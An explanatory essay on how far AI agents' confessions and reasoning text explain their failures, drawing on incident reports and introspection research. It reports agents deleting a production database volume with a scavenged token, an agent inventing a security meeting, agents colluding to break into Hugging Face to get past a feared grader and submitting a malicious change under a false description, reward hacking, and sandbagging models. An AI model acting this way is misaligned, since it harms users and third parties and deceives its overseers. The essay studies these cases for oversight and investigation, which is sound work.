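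The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into credentials that did not match. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage unit that holds a database's files. It searched for an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single request containing the token and the volume's ID.

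Crane asked the agent why it had done this and published its answer, which opens by quoting a rule against guessing, written in capital letters. The agent wrote that it had "guessed" that a deletion sent through Railway's API, the interface for other programs, would affect only staging. It added that it had not read Railway's documentation or checked whether the volume was shared between environments. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It concluded that it had "violated every principle I was given".

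Much of this could be checked against a session log, which would show whether the agent looked up the volume or opened the documentation before it sent the request. The word "guessed" is harder to verify because it describes how the agent made its decision. Reasoning text from before the deletion might show that the agent had assumed the request would affect only staging, but Crane's post does not include any.

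The rule the agent cited in its confession also did not exactly cover what the agent had done. It prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them, but a request to delete a storage volume is not a git command. The agent argued that deleting a volume is far worse than the examples in the rule, which is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose. This argument does not show that anyone had given the agent a rule about storage volumes, or that the git rule influenced its decision.

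Crane took the confession as proof that the agent had ignored its safety instructions, and concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". That conclusion holds even without the confession, because the request went through. He also recalled an earlier case in which a Cursor agent kept running commands after a user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". He wrote that a Cursor employee acknowledged "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement". Users may be unable to tell a fault in the harness from a model disregarding an instruction, and an agent could apologise for disobedience when the cause was a bug it had no information about.

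### What Railway could add

Abdelwahab, who was Railway's head of solutions according to Crane, gave the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It covers the token, the deletion interface and the backups.

| Condition | Railway's account | What the agent could have found out |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | It gave access to everything in the account | That the token worked, once the request succeeded |
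| Deletion through the API | It took effect immediately, while the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo it | The difference, if the documentation described it |
| Backups | The request made them look unavailable, but offsite copies survived | The documented warning that wiping a volume deletes its backups |

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He wrote that Railway had given him no warning that it could also delete production volumes, and that every token was "effectively root", with unlimited access. Abdelwahab disagreed in part, noting that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment. But he conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make this choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required. Crane had also asked for tokens limited to a single kind of operation, such as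 managing domains, but Abdelwahab did not describe one.

Nothing in the request showed that the volume was in production. It consisted of the token, the instruction to delete and an identification code, which would look much the same for a volume that held only test data. The agent could have looked up the code, so its admission that it had not checked is a fair account of its part. A token limited to staging or a delay before deletion would have made the mistake harmless. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway had since introduced the 48-hour delay for API deletions.

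Railway's backups show how hard it can be to say whether data is lost. Crane quoted a warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and reported that his latest recoverable copy was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything newer. He spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the database from what Abdelwahab called "disaster backups", which it keeps offsite whether or not a customer has set up backups.

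In the Replit case, the agent immediately gave a wrong answer about whether the data could be recovered. Railway needed more than a day to answer the same question for PocketOS, even though it had the records, and the correct answer depended on details that neither a customer nor an agent could see. In the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer asked Railway for the same kind of recovery after deleting a database's contents with a command run inside the database. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios", because PocketOS had lost a whole volume, and Railway keeps a snapshot when a volume is deleted.

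The published confessions from Replit's and Cursor's agents are mostly accurate about what the agents did, but they omit the conditions that allowed it. This is partly because each agent had a list of rules in its context window, which it could easily draw on when a user asked about its conduct, but no comparable list of the platform's weaknesses. A company that took such a confession as a full diagnosis would probably add more rules, whereas the main changes at Replit and Railway were barriers that work whatever the agent does.

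An agent's confession can leave out an important cause even when the model is able to read about it. The PocketOS agent searched for a token and took one from an unrelated file. The deletion depended on these steps because it required a token with enough access. They would have been in the agent's history, but the answer that Crane published does not mention them.

Railway's account is also limited, because the company could speak for its platform, but Cursor makes the agent and Anthropic makes the model. Abdelwahab was interpreting the agent's behaviour from outside, much as Crane did, when he wrote that it had decided deletion was "a reasonable step toward fixing something unrelated". His post also recommends Railway's own agent and tools as safer alternatives. He claims that an agent using the company's official connection cannot "go rogue" because the set of tools is fixed, but the agent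 could still do damage if one of those tools is unsafe.

### Project Vend and a meeting that did not take place

Anthropic had more direct knowledge of an agent's behaviour in Project Vend, an experiment in which Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. Anthropic published its report that June. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and nicknamed Claudius, chose products, set prices and dealt with customers. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, helped with the experiment and did the physical work.

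On 31 March the agent described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to look for other suppliers. It later claimed to have signed a contract in person at the cartoon family's address in The Simpsons. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, the agent tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security team.

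The agent's notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team, who had supposedly told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a real person, as an April Fool's joke. It was April 1, but the meeting had not taken place and nobody at Anthropic had played such a joke. After giving staff this explanation, the agent stopped claiming to be a person.

The explanation accounted for the strange claims, the timing and the return to normal, but it relied on a change to the model itself, which the agent had no way to observe. Recording the meeting in its notes made the problem worse, because an invented meeting would look the same as a real one when the agent reread the notes later. The agent's recovery is not evidence for the explanation either, because the behaviour could have stopped for other reasons, such as the staff's objections or the change of topic.

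Anthropic could reject this account without knowing the real cause, because it only had to establish that no meeting had occurred. It wrote that it did not understand what had triggered the confusion or how the agent had recovered. It did mention that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive. For example, the set-up described the agent's messages as emails when they were going through Slack, a workplace chat service. To find out whether this contributed, Anthropic would have had to run the shop again with the channel correctly described, preferably many times, and its report does not describe such a test.

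## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: an investigation with the agents' recorded reasoning

Anthropic could not say why Claudius had invented its meeting. Investigators had better evidence about a much larger failure in July 2026, because they had the reasoning text that the agents wrote as they worked. Two reports on it appeared on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI, which was running the agents. The other is by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was written by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

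OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit flaws in software. About 95% of the agents in the incident ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but between 8 and 13 July about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Some 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got into parts of its production systems and copied private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone knew who was behind it. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

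### What the agents wrote as they acted

In an ExploitGym task, an agent must use one specified vulnerability in a program to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because the specified vulnerability cannot be used to obtain the flag. The agent that started the main message board had one of these tasks. After hours of work, it concluded that the program discarded the output it needed. It then posted a request for ideas.

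Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. According to METR, they could have submitted those flags and received full marks. They didn't, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and took it to mean that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified vulnerability. METR believes OpenAI had no such check. The mistake was reasonable, since the agents' instructions also said that other approaches would fail. The agents then put most of their effort into learning how the supposed check worked and how to get past it, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

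Words like "believed" and "wanted" refer here to what the agents wrote and how they acted on it. METR had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Each agent could receive more than one label. The model labeled 97 agents as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts, 66 in gaining credentials or infrastructure for general use, and 21 in helping other agents. When it had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.

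The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the "target server, not HF infra". Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Objections occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent dropped the idea of emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset after another agent objected that this would be social engineering. But a search of all the transcripts found at most six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

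### The causes OpenAI named

OpenAI attributed the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, a model that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew it away from its goal. It also described habits the model had acquired in training and safeguards that were switched off for the test.

The evidence on impossible tasks is fairly strong. For 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), no model had ever produced a correct answer, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed. Part of this difference may reflect time, because an agent that solves its task can stop, while one with an impossible task keeps searching. OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the board.

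METR reports that ExploitGym's designers put the share of impossible tasks higher, at 30–40%. Both figures could be right if OpenAI's scoring accepted a correct flag however an agent obtained it, because its count of solved tasks could then include some that nobody can solve in the intended way.

To find causes in training, OpenAI searched the reasoning text of past training runs. It found cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in a way its designers did not intend. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got access to the hidden original, copied it, and received a positive reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the site had no function for this. The agent gained more control of the system than it was supposed to have, changed the time, and was also rewarded.

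OpenAI measured how often unauthorised probing and communication occurred in one of the training runs behind the research model. Probing of the surrounding systems increased as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious cases, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI had trained this model to persist and to collaborate with other agents, and some of the training took place while agents were already using an earlier, unintended message board. OpenAI wrote that rewards for improvised communication "likely" made the idea of a message board more obvious to the model in July.

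A rising rate during training is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it, since OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the rewards it suspected. For safeguards, OpenAI made a direct comparison by running ExploitGym with the system prompt and harness from its products instead of the simpler ones it uses for research models. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than a hundredth of its previous level. OpenAI did not name the model it tested this way, and it had already locked away the research model that led the attack.

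OpenAI's staff missed warnings, and this contributed to the intrusion, although OpenAI treats it as a matter of incident response. An internal team saw agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal server as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After a server failure in early July, OpenAI fixed some weaknesses and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response had understood the significance of the message board. OpenAI wrote that its current monitoring of reasoning text would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

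### What the agents knew, got wrong and could not know

| Contributing cause | In the agents' reasoning | What they could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Often a correct conclusion that the task had no solution | Whether anyone had intended this |
| The supposed check on how they got the flag | A false belief that it existed | How OpenAI had set up the scoring |
| Messages from other agents | The requests, arguments and discoveries they had read | How their training had shaped their response |
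| Rewards in training | A tendency to persist and look for another route | Which past behaviour had earned rewards |
| Missing safeguards | The instructions they had received | The protections that OpenAI uses in its products |
| Missed warnings | Nothing | What staff had seen and decided since May |

Many agents were right about the first cause, because they had the program and could study it to show that a task was impossible. They could not have discovered the mistake about scoring by reading more carefully, because OpenAI had set up the test differently from how the paper described it. Some agents ran experiments to learn more about the scorer, but they found only the beginning of the command that started it.

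Agents were less reliable when they explained the message board. According to METR's paraphrase, the agent that started the main board reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. METR thinks the agent did not fully understand that its own messages had given others the idea. The agent was partly right, because other agents had set up a smaller board about five hours earlier, which it had not seen. Neither the agent's explanation nor METR's includes the training that OpenAI thinks prepared the model to communicate in this way.

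### Reasons recorded before an action and explanations given afterwards

Reasoning written before an action is better evidence than a later confession, partly because nobody has yet asked the agent to explain itself. Jason Lemkin's question supplied most of the wording of the Replit agent's confession. The ExploitGym agents wrote their reasons without such a question and before they knew the outcome, so investigators can compare a stated reason with what the agent did next.

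One agent, for instance, had prepared an experiment to learn more about the scorer. Shortly before submitting its task, it estimated that the experiment would add little and might cause the task to fail, so it removed it. The agent recorded this reasoning before acting on it, whereas a reason given only afterwards could have been a plausible story made up to fit the deletion.

Reasoning text also preserves mistakes that a later explanation might correct. A model that searched the web today could read in METR's report that the check the agents feared did not exist. Its account of the attack might then describe the scoring more accurately but be a worse record of what the agents had believed.

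The agents also wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the grader, and METR's search found no sign that they were shaping this text to fool the grader. One agent did wonder whether its thoughts were "necessarily logged". METR does not know why the agents were so unconcerned, but suggests that training may have taught them not to worry about graders reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it.

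An agent's reasons could still come from other agents. One agent had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, then hesitated. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would save hundreds of others. The hesitant agent reasoned that the result had "high value to many" and decided to go ahead. This argument appears in its reasoning text before the decision, but it came from the other agent. Ezell and colleagues' caution about reasoning text applies here too, and experiments have tried to measure how faithfully such text reflects the process behind an action.

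Even faithful reasoning text would not contain a model's training history. The research model had gone through training while an earlier message board was in use, yet when one agent found the board in July, it wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". We would expect this reaction if training had given the model a habit but no record of where it came from. Similarly, in METR's paraphrase, an agent described as altruistic an action that would help others but not itself. OpenAI thinks the agents' collaboration came from training with an official tool for working together, where cooperation was useful. Both explanations can be true, because the agent's is about the immediate choice and OpenAI's is about why the model tended to make it.

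OpenAI found evidence about training in the reasoning text of earlier runs. Each transcript covered only one run, so only someone with the archive could see the increase across runs. An agent working on an ExploitGym task did not have the archive.

Nobody appears to have published a later explanation from the agents to compare with their recorded reasons. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, and METR could not question it. The closest example is an account by GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR used to analyse the transcripts. An agent had submitted a harmful code change to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's first summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked Sol to review the episode again, it suggested that its first summary might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents had approved the change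 and the agent might have thought that the owner had too. Sol had the transcript and was explaining another agent's conduct, but its account was still more forgiving than the evidence justified.

### What the investigators could examine

In July, before it began this investigation, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR considered necessary for a full investigation and further experiments it thought would help. The August investigation included only some of this.

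| What METR had proposed | What it had in August |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, with a little over 90% of agents' activity on the main board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
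| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

METR had estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The agreed questions covered the agents' actions, instructions and reasoning, but not how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether OpenAI's remedies would work.

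On METR's first visit, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI supplied a much broader set for the third visit, and METR revised its report substantially. METR also found that about 7% of the transcripts were unreliable in places, whereas OpenAI wrote that no tampering it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use.

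OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. The private version had more than a hundred verbatim excerpts of reasoning text, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so METR had to paraphrase some of the rest. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. That is reassuring about the events of July, but one acknowledged redaction concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the research model, which outsiders would need to know to assess OpenAI's explanation of the model's habits.

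The investigators also depended heavily on an OpenAI model. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read, so agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. The agents produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. In one case, an agent made up differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and METR could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled the investigators, though it found no specific case of this. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, described a more common problem in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, saying the analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the agents' own reasoning.

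This weakness affects the labels for why agents joined the attack more than the count of messages on the board, which depends little on how a model interprets an agent's motives. The labels depend heavily on that interpretation, and a credulous analyst is likely to accept the reasons agents gave.

### The developer's account as a standard

The two August reports disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and presented the attack as an attempt to find or steal answers. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. METR and Redwood Research told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents had already worked out how to generate the answer to any task. Comparisons between a model's explanation and a postmortem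 usually treat the postmortem as more reliable, and this disagreement shows where that can go wrong.

METR's explanation fits the peak of the attack better, since agents that can calculate every flag have less need to steal one. But its figures do not rule out OpenAI's explanation, because most of the agents it sampled were also interested in solutions or in records of other attempts. METR acknowledged that the two motives were often hard to separate. The reports also cover different periods, and OpenAI's goes back to May, when agents were looking for missing files and none of them yet had the method for calculating flags.

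Hiding the answers better would help if the agents wanted answers, but it would do little if they were trying to get past a check on their conduct. OpenAI's discussion of causes mentions attempts to trick the grader, but it does not mention that much of the agents' work was based on a mistaken fear of a check that did not exist.

OpenAI also did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that a company can use unchanged or adapt, and Forlini reported that OpenAI did not respond to a question about this. METR described the instructions only in general terms. Without the exact wording, outsiders cannot judge how strongly the instructions encouraged the false belief about scoring.

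The two reports are not fully independent. OpenAI supplied the transcripts, and METR's investigation informed part of OpenAI's report. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the agreed scope did not include checking its claims. Both reports cover the agents' actions and stated reasons, so a reader can compare the two accounts. Only OpenAI makes the claims about rewards, rising rates of misbehaviour and training alongside an earlier message board. Those claims are the best available explanation of why the model was disposed to act as it did, but no outsider has confirmed them.

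Critics objected to these terms. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI had dictated them and limited the investigation to the week of the attack. The formal period was longer, but nearly all the evidence that the investigators read came from that week. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the limits of the investigation "terrifying" and pointed out that OpenAI had missed chances to spot the activity since May. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic US representative, told The Indian Express that he could not be sure the incident was unprecedented, because companies report such events voluntarily. He wants reporting to be mandatory.

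METR defended the investigation as an excellent precedent. It took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It described OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and noted that the company had twice invited the investigators back to fill gaps in the data. METR used AI analysts and argued that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the same time without them.

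The investigators also wrote that they had worried about discouraging other companies from giving outsiders access. They acknowledged that these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by their substantive claims and conclusions. They did not identify the affected passages.

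## Experiments that plant a known cause and ask the model about it

The investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion had to infer the causes of the agents' behaviour from their text. Researchers can also plant a cause, check that it changes what a model does, and see whether the model's own account includes it. Because they know the cause in advance, they can score the account.

### Hints in the question

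Researchers can plant a cause most easily in the context window. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, then repeat the question with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account of the model's reasoning would mention the hint.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint as the planted cause. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Young (2026) reports these figures in *Lie to Me* and repeats the experiment with 12 models whose weights anyone can download.

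Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. All the hints for a given question pointed to the same wrong option. Five kinds of hint were text added to the question, and the models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 of the runs with those hints, or about a third. Young then used two automatic methods to measure how often the reasoning text acknowledged the hint.

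| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Acknowledged, by phrase search and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believed this option was right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag gave this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
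| Someone had taken this option from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The methods' results differ most on the professor hint. The phrase search counted any mention of the professor as an acknowledgement, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. If a model writes that a professor favours B and then argues for B on other grounds, it has mentioned the hint without admitting that the hint mattered.

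The rates also varied between models, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, and a model's size hardly predicted its rate. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported for it. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model may explain the difference. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little without the hints and scoring method used to produce it.

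In some of these cases the hint may have had no influence, and the model would then have had nothing to acknowledge. Young ran each question only once without a hint, and a hosted model can give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero. If chance had moved 3% of answers to the hinted option, it would account for about 180 of the 650 switches that followed the claim about an earlier conversation.

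Using a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt asked for exactly one option, so many models may just have answered briefly.

Training can also teach a model to use a hint without mentioning it. Models that learned to exploit hints for reward during Chen and colleagues' reinforcement learning acknowledged doing so in less than 2% of cases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, wrote openly about getting past a grader. One possible reason is that a hint can change a single choice without planning, whereas an attack takes many steps that the model has to plan in text. In either setting, finding a cause in the reasoning text is much better evidence than failing to find one.

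Nobody in these experiments asked the models why they had changed their answers. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that such studies measure what a model reports spontaneously, which may be less than it can report when asked. A direct question about the professor might produce more admissions, but it would also give the model the answer, as Lemkin's question did for Replit's agent.

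Planted hints are also artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues looked instead for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. A model might argue that river A is longer than river B and, in a separate conversation, that B is longer than A. Something other than the stated facts must have contributed to at least one of those answers. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

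### Habits that a model learned in training

A hint stays in the context window, where the model can reread it. To test whether a model can describe something it learned in training, researchers have to keep the training examples out of the conversation.

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour, then asked them about their attitude to risk. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the models described their new tendencies with significant accuracy. Models that had learned to write insecure code could also state that their code was insecure.

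*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) offers an explanation for the result about code that doesn't require the model to examine itself. The models' original training text may already have linked unsafe code with descriptions of it as unsafe, so fine-tuning on the code could have made those descriptions more likely too.

Plunkett and colleagues planted preferences that no such link could reveal. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions for 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, was always buying a flat. Each character had five randomly drawn weights between −100 and +100, one for each feature of the options, and chose the option with the higher score:

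score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

x₁ to x₅ are the option's values on the five features, on a common scale, and w₁ to w₅ are the character's weights. In an invented case with only two features, Macbeth gives floor area a weight of −50 and ceiling height a weight of +80. Flat A has values of 0.9 and 0.3, so its score is −45 + 24 = −21. Flat B has values of 0.4 and 0.6, so its score is −20 + 48 = 28, and Macbeth chooses B. The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights. Common sense would not have helped them guess weights like Macbeth's, because most buyers want more floor area.

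Plunkett and colleagues then used new choices to work out the weights the models were actually using, and asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each feature. The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match. Without the fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. The fine-tuned models could therefore partly describe how they made their choices, although a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the weights unexplained.

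Further training on correct reports for half the characters made the reports for the other half more accurate, raising the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80. The training also improved reports about preferences that the fine-tuning had not changed, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o.

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. When the models learned to use a weight, they may also have learned to report it. If so, the reports would be just as useful, but they would give little reason to trust what the models say about other kinds of causes.

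### Training models to describe changes to their weights

Since untrained reports are unreliable, other researchers have trained models to describe what fine-tuning changed in them. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 altered versions of a model, each with its own hidden topic and trigger. One version brought up American basketball only if the user's message began with a code starting with 432. They trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to make 4,660 of these versions name their topics, and tested it on the remaining 100.

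A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5. Versions of the small model Qwen3-4B that had learned a hidden topic averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. But when Goel and colleagues tried the same adapter on models that had learned a piece of news instead, the average was only 1.25.

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used larger models and many more kinds of behaviour, such as harmful role-play and errors that appear only after a trigger. Its main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were further trained not to confess them. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 models described their behaviour correctly at least once. An AI auditor that could use the adapter identified the behaviour in 59% of its investigations, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The auditor had ten guesses per investigation, so the 59% does not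 measure how often the models' descriptions were right.

The adapter also made models report habits they did not have. In one test, Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two models that sandbagged, or deliberately did badly on evaluations. These models reported something like sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses, compared with 15.8% for similar models without the habit. If one model in 20 were sandbagging, one such report would raise the probability that the model was sandbagging from 5% to only about 10%.

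Without an adapter, larger Qwen3 models described their habits no better than smaller ones, and models of every size were correct less than 10% of the time. With an adapter, accuracy rose with model size, from 37.7% in the smallest model to 77.3% in the largest. Even a very small adapter, acting on a single layer, reached 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the information is already in the model and that the adapter mostly helps the model report it.

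### A habit is easier to name than its origin

A model that says it often mentions goblins has described a behaviour, but not the reward that caused it. The experiments have been much more successful at getting models to report their behaviours than the causes of those behaviours.

In the closest planted equivalent, Shenoy and colleagues put 100 general questions to a model that other researchers had built to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. The model reported 2 of its 52 behaviours without an adapter and 16 with one. None of its answers mentioned trying to get high scores from the reward model, which was the aim behind all 52 behaviours.

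Despite that result, the model may still have had the information, because its makers had trained it to conceal its aim and the adapter had learned to report only one behaviour per model. Even so, a model that can list 16 symptoms but not their common cause would be of limited help to an engineer, who could fix the symptoms one by one and leave the reward in place.

Another test by Shenoy and colleagues suggests why a behavior's origins are hard to recover. They fine-tuned nine models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. With the adapter, seven of the nine reported at least once that they no longer refused such requests, but none mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues explain that this is because the cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages, which the models did not learn to produce. A reward signal is even further from the model's own text, because it is a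 number that the model never reads or writes.

Goel and colleagues came closer to testing whether models can identify an origin when they fine-tuned models on 100 invented news stories that all expanded on one headline. With an adapter trained for this task, versions of Qwen3-4B recovered the headline with an average score of 4.22 out of 5, although it never appeared as a sentence in the stories. But the models had learned to write those stories, so recovering the headline is more like remembering a subject than knowing why a developer chose it.

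When Goel and colleagues retrained the adapter to report the three-digit trigger code instead of the topic, it got none of 100 right in any of the five models they tried, about what guessing would achieve. They suggest that it may be harder to work back from a behaviour to the input that triggers it than to produce the behaviour. Users often want to know the trigger after a failure, although it is not the behaviour's origin in training.

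The notation in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes the limit easier to see. It writes a fine-tuned model's weights as

θᵢ = θ₀ + τᵢ

where θ₀ stands for the original weights and τᵢ for the change that fine-tuning made. The adapter's task is to make the model answer questions about the behaviour that τᵢ produces. But different kinds of training can produce similar changes. A developer could make a model flatter users by rewarding thumbs-up ratings or by giving it examples of flattery, and a correct description of the resulting behaviour would not settle which had happened.

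Weights can contain traces of the training data. *Imprint Reader* (2026), a paper on describing weight changes in plain language, cites earlier research that used outside tools, not the model itself, to reconstruct training samples from a model's weights.

### Concepts injected into the calculation

Researchers can also plant a cause while the model is answering. As a model processes text, each layer passes numbers called activations to the next. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed these activations in Anthropic's Claude models and asked the models what they noticed.

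Conversation alone would not have been a reliable test. Lindsey cites earlier research in which models failed to describe accurately how they had done a calculation. For instance, a model asked how it added two numbers could describe the digit-carrying method taught in schools because that explanation is common in its training text, regardless of how its layers had computed the sum.

Lindsey obtained the pattern for a word such as "dust" by recording Claude's activations when a prompt asked about dust and subtracting the average for other words. He told the model that he might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected one. An answer counted as a success only if it reported the injection before mentioning the word, because otherwise the model could have found the word by reading its own answer.

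Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the injection used the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Lindsey also injected the patterns during unrelated questions to which the normal answer was no. Claude did not answer yes more often, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the successes.

But most trials failed, and in some the injected concept affected Claude's answer even though Claude did not report it. After an injection of "ocean", for example, Claude denied noticing anything and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

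Success also depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one. Only 2 of the 50 answers showed signs of recognising the injected concept. This version is closer to a real failure, because users don't normally know a fault exists and so can't tell the model what to look for.

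A model may also notice a disturbance and then make up what it was about. When Lindsey injected random patterns with no known meaning, Claude reported an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials and named things such as "mirror" or "Pennsylvania". He suspects that Claude made up these details. A follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), tells the model that half the trials contain no injection, and scores detecting an injection separately from naming the right concept.

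### Words that the model did not choose

In another experiment, Lindsey gave Claude a sentence and asked which word came to mind. Instead of letting it answer, he inserted a random word, such as "bread", as its reply, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually answered, correctly, that the word was an accident.

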